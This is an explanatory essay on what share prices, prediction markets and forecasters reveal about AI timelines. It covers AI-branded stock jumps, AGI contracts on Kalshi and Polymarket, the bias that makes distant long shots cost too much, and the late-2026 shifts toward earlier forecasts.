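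Many of these companies were small and so probably hard to short, but such shares are likely to be overpriced by only 5% to 30%, far less than the 74% gain. A shortage of short sellers is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Cooper and colleagues also found no sign that the shares fell back afterwards, which is some evidence that buyers had not overpaid. But the name changes dated from 1998 and 1999, so the study ended before the crash could correct the prices.

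After the crash, companies began to drop ".com" from their names, and their shares rose when they did, according to Rau's summary of a later study. Other researchers found bigger gains at companies that also changed their strategy, so investors cared at least somewhat about the underlying business.

For AI, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 consists mainly of individual cases. In April 2026 the shoe company Allbirds announced that it would rent out AI chips under the name NewBird AI, and its shares rose several-fold in a day. In February 2026 Algorhythm Holdings, a tiny company that used to sell karaoke machines, announced that its AI software let customers handle several times as much freight without hiring. Algorhythm's shares jumped, and those of C.H. Robinson, a large freight broker that investors can easily short, fell about 15%. An AI label can therefore also lower the share prices of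 companies that investors think AI will replace.

Private investors have been caught too. In April 2025 American prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $40m, with fraud. They alleged that workers in the Philippines were making the purchases that the company attributed to AI.

Newspapers report the most dramatic examples, so an average of these cases would not be comparable to the 74%. The cases do show that a rise in a small company's shares after it mentions AI is almost no evidence about AI.

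### What the prediction markets ask

A "yes" contract in a prediction market pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who doubts the event can buy "no", which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. One "yes" and one "no" together always pay $1, so their prices add up to roughly $1. People read a "yes" price of 12 cents as a 12% chance. Buyers of "no" don't have to borrow anything or meet margin calls, and they can lose only what they paid.

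The contracts closest to an AI timeline concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* lists a series of them from the American exchange Kalshi. In spring 2026, their prices implied a 15% chance that OpenAI would achieve AGI before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. That works out to about a 13% chance in each year from 2027 through 2029 if OpenAI has not already achieved it, so traders apparently did not favor any particular year.

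Despite the title, the contracts pay out if OpenAI *announces* that it has achieved AGI. The company could build AGI and not announce it, or announce it early to impress customers. Under OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, a panel of experts would have checked any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI also had contractual reasons to time its announcement carefully. A "yes" contract would pay nothing if Anthropic or Google reached AGI first.

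Polymarket, a prediction market that runs on cryptocurrency, had a similar contract for the end of 2026. The contract can be settled by an announcement from any official representative of OpenAI or by a consensus of credible reporting. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* notes that the contract relies on several sources but has no rule for conflicts between them. Settlement goes through a system called UMA, in which someone proposes an outcome and puts up a deposit. If anyone disputes the outcome, holders of UMA's own cryptocurrency vote on it. In July 2025 these voters had to decide whether President Zelensky of Ukraine had worn a suit, a question on which people had traded more than $200m, and "AGI" is considerably harder to define than "suit". The law firm Steptoe warns that traders who find a contract's terms unclear may see themselves as wronged investors.

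Even a question that looks simple can have two answers. In November, traders on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* gave a 66% chance to a range of $1,500bn to $1,750bn. At the end of its first day of trading, Anthropic's value was above that range counting all potential shares and below it counting only issued ones.

### How much money is behind the prices

The table compares the AGI contracts with other Polymarket contracts about AI. The 12-cent price comes from ClearMarket, and the other figures for the first four contracts come from Struct, which tracks trading on Polymarket.

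| Polymarket contract | Date of figures | Price of "yes" | Total traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI by the end of 2025 | After expiry | 0.1 cents | $358,000 |
| OpenAI announces AGI by the end of 2026 | June 2026 | 12 cents | $78,000 |
| Anthropic has the best AI model at the end of June 2026 | June 2026 | 85 cents | $1.82m |
| Nvidia is the largest company on 30 June 2026 | June 2026 | 94 cents | $3.15m |
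| Anthropic's value when it lists (all ranges) | November 2026 | – | $319,000 |

About 500 people had traded the 2026 AGI contract, and its liquidity, roughly the money available to trade against, was $9,139. If a sceptic could buy $8,000 of "no" at 88 cents without moving the price, being right would earn them about $1,090 after seven months. For a professional, the time needed to read the rules would cost more than that. One enthusiast with a few thousand dollars could also move the price by several cents, and traders with much more money would have little reason to move it back.

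In August 2026, the trade publication PYMNTS and the exchange Crypto.com started a regulated prediction market on how AI affects people and businesses (Webster, 2026, *AI Disruption Has Plenty of Opinions. Now It Has a Prediction Market*). Questions about jobs or company results should be easier to settle than questions about AGI, but their answers are weaker evidence of when very capable AI will arrive.

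### Why distant long shots cost too much

Betting on "no" can be unattractive even in a large market with perfect rules, because the money is tied up until the contract ends. Suppose that an event has a 2% chance of happening within four years, and that a government bond pays 4% a year. A "no" contract pays 98 cents on average, four years from now, so today it is worth

0.98 ÷ 1.04⁴ = $0.84.

If "no" costs 84 cents, then "yes" costs 16. A sceptic who is certain that the true chance is 2% would think that price eight times too high. But buying "no" would earn only 4% a year, the same as the bond, so there is no extra profit in correcting the price.

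Somebody still has to buy "yes" at 16 cents and lose most of their money on average. The buyer may be an enthusiast, someone who enjoys long shots, or someone who wants insurance against losing a job to AI. Without such buyers, the price could fall as low as 1.7 cents. Below that, "yes" would be a better investment than the bond. For any true chance *p*, the price can sit anywhere between *p* ÷ 1.04⁴ and 1 − (1 − *p*) ÷ 1.04⁴ without offering a trader a higher average return than the bond does.

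| True chance | Lowest stable price | Highest stable price |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.7 cents | 16 cents |
| 10% | 9 cents | 23 cents |
| 50% | 43 cents | 57 cents |
| 98% | 84 cents | 98 cents |

The range is about 14.5 cents wide whatever the event's probability, which matters little for an event with an even chance but a lot for an unlikely one. The range widens with time, so over eight years, "yes" on an event with a 2% chance could cost 28 cents.

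A platform can shrink the range by paying interest on stakes. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions as well as idle cash in late 2024, at a variable rate that started around 4%. In 2025 Polymarket introduced a 4% yearly reward on selected long-dated contracts, mostly about politics. If bonds pay 4% and the platform pays 3%, the highest stable price for the 2% event drops from 16 cents to about 6 cents. If the platform pays the full 4%, it drops to 2 cents.

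The bias explains only part of the AGI prices. Even if Kalshi paid no interest, a trader who put the chance of an announcement before 2030 at about 35% would do equally well buying "no" at 56 cents or buying a bond, so tied-up money can account for at most nine of the 44 points. It accounts for about two points of Polymarket's 12-cent contract, which has seven months left. The vague rules and the small sums are bigger problems for both. A "yes" on transformative AI might also pay out when money matters little, which would lower its price.

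### Forecasts without a stake

People who forecast without betting have no money to tie up, so their forecasts avoid this bias, but they lose no money when they are wrong. Such forecasts have also become cheap. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions. Alexander used to find prediction markets frustrating because they covered few questions and traders exploited the wording of the rules. The AI systems' good record on questions that settle within months is still limited evidence that they can predict the date of transformative AI, and researchers are still working out how well they do on less conventional questions.

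The most closely watched human forecasts moved sharply in November 2026. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the non-profit AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. Progress looked slower than that for most of the following year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated it at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised the estimate to about 75% in July. By then their forecasts had already begun to shift to earlier dates. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

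On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define its arrival as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In the update, they also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

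Their largest piece of evidence was METR's report on Anthropic. METR combined many test results into one score. The score rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 points a year after that, 1.9 times as fast, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, progress was roughly 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of the project's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

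Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point of benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
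| Run the project's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement among these dates should not reassure us much, because most of the methods draw on the same few sources, chiefly METR's report and AI companies' statements about themselves. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports may be too bullish. METR's estimate of 1.9 also depends on how it rates the difficulty of the tests, and other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. METR had evidence that growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but the public version of the report omits it.

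Three days later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed position. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His reasons included METR's report, OpenAI's figures on its heaviest internal users, whose daily use of coding agents rose from around $1,000 to over $7,000 each during the summer, and Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

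Patel's main argument came from mathematics, where AI had gone from failing at school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI proves things well but shows little sign of asking deep questions or founding new fields. Patel replied that AI research needs those abilities much less than mathematics does, because laboratories mostly want to know which of many recipes trains a better model, and they can find out by experiment. This reply works well for improvements that show up in a quick test, but less well for those that only a full-scale training run can confirm. When a reader objected that AI was nowhere near this good in an ordinary job, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, largely agreed that poor learning on the job holds current models back. The forecast therefore depends on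 AI research being easier to automate than most office work.

The two shifts are not independent. Patel relied on the same METR report and thanked Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for help with the essay.

Neither shift was based on market prices, and Anthropic's shares had not begun trading. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the project's August forecast, came closest to using market evidence when it added AI companies' revenue as a possible way to estimate when AI would automate programming. Revenue is what customers pay for AI now, so a shortage of short sellers cannot inflate it as it can a share price.

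Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had access to the same public evidence but expected a longer wait. In a conversation with Kokotajlo on 27 November, which Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil put the chance of a software-only explosion within three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. In a software-only explosion, AI keeps finding better methods on a fixed stock of chips, and each improvement speeds up the next. Erdil doubts that the evidence shows this loop can run for long without more computing power and data. His median date for full automation is 2040.

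Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts for 2027 will be much easier to check than any forecast for 2040. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.
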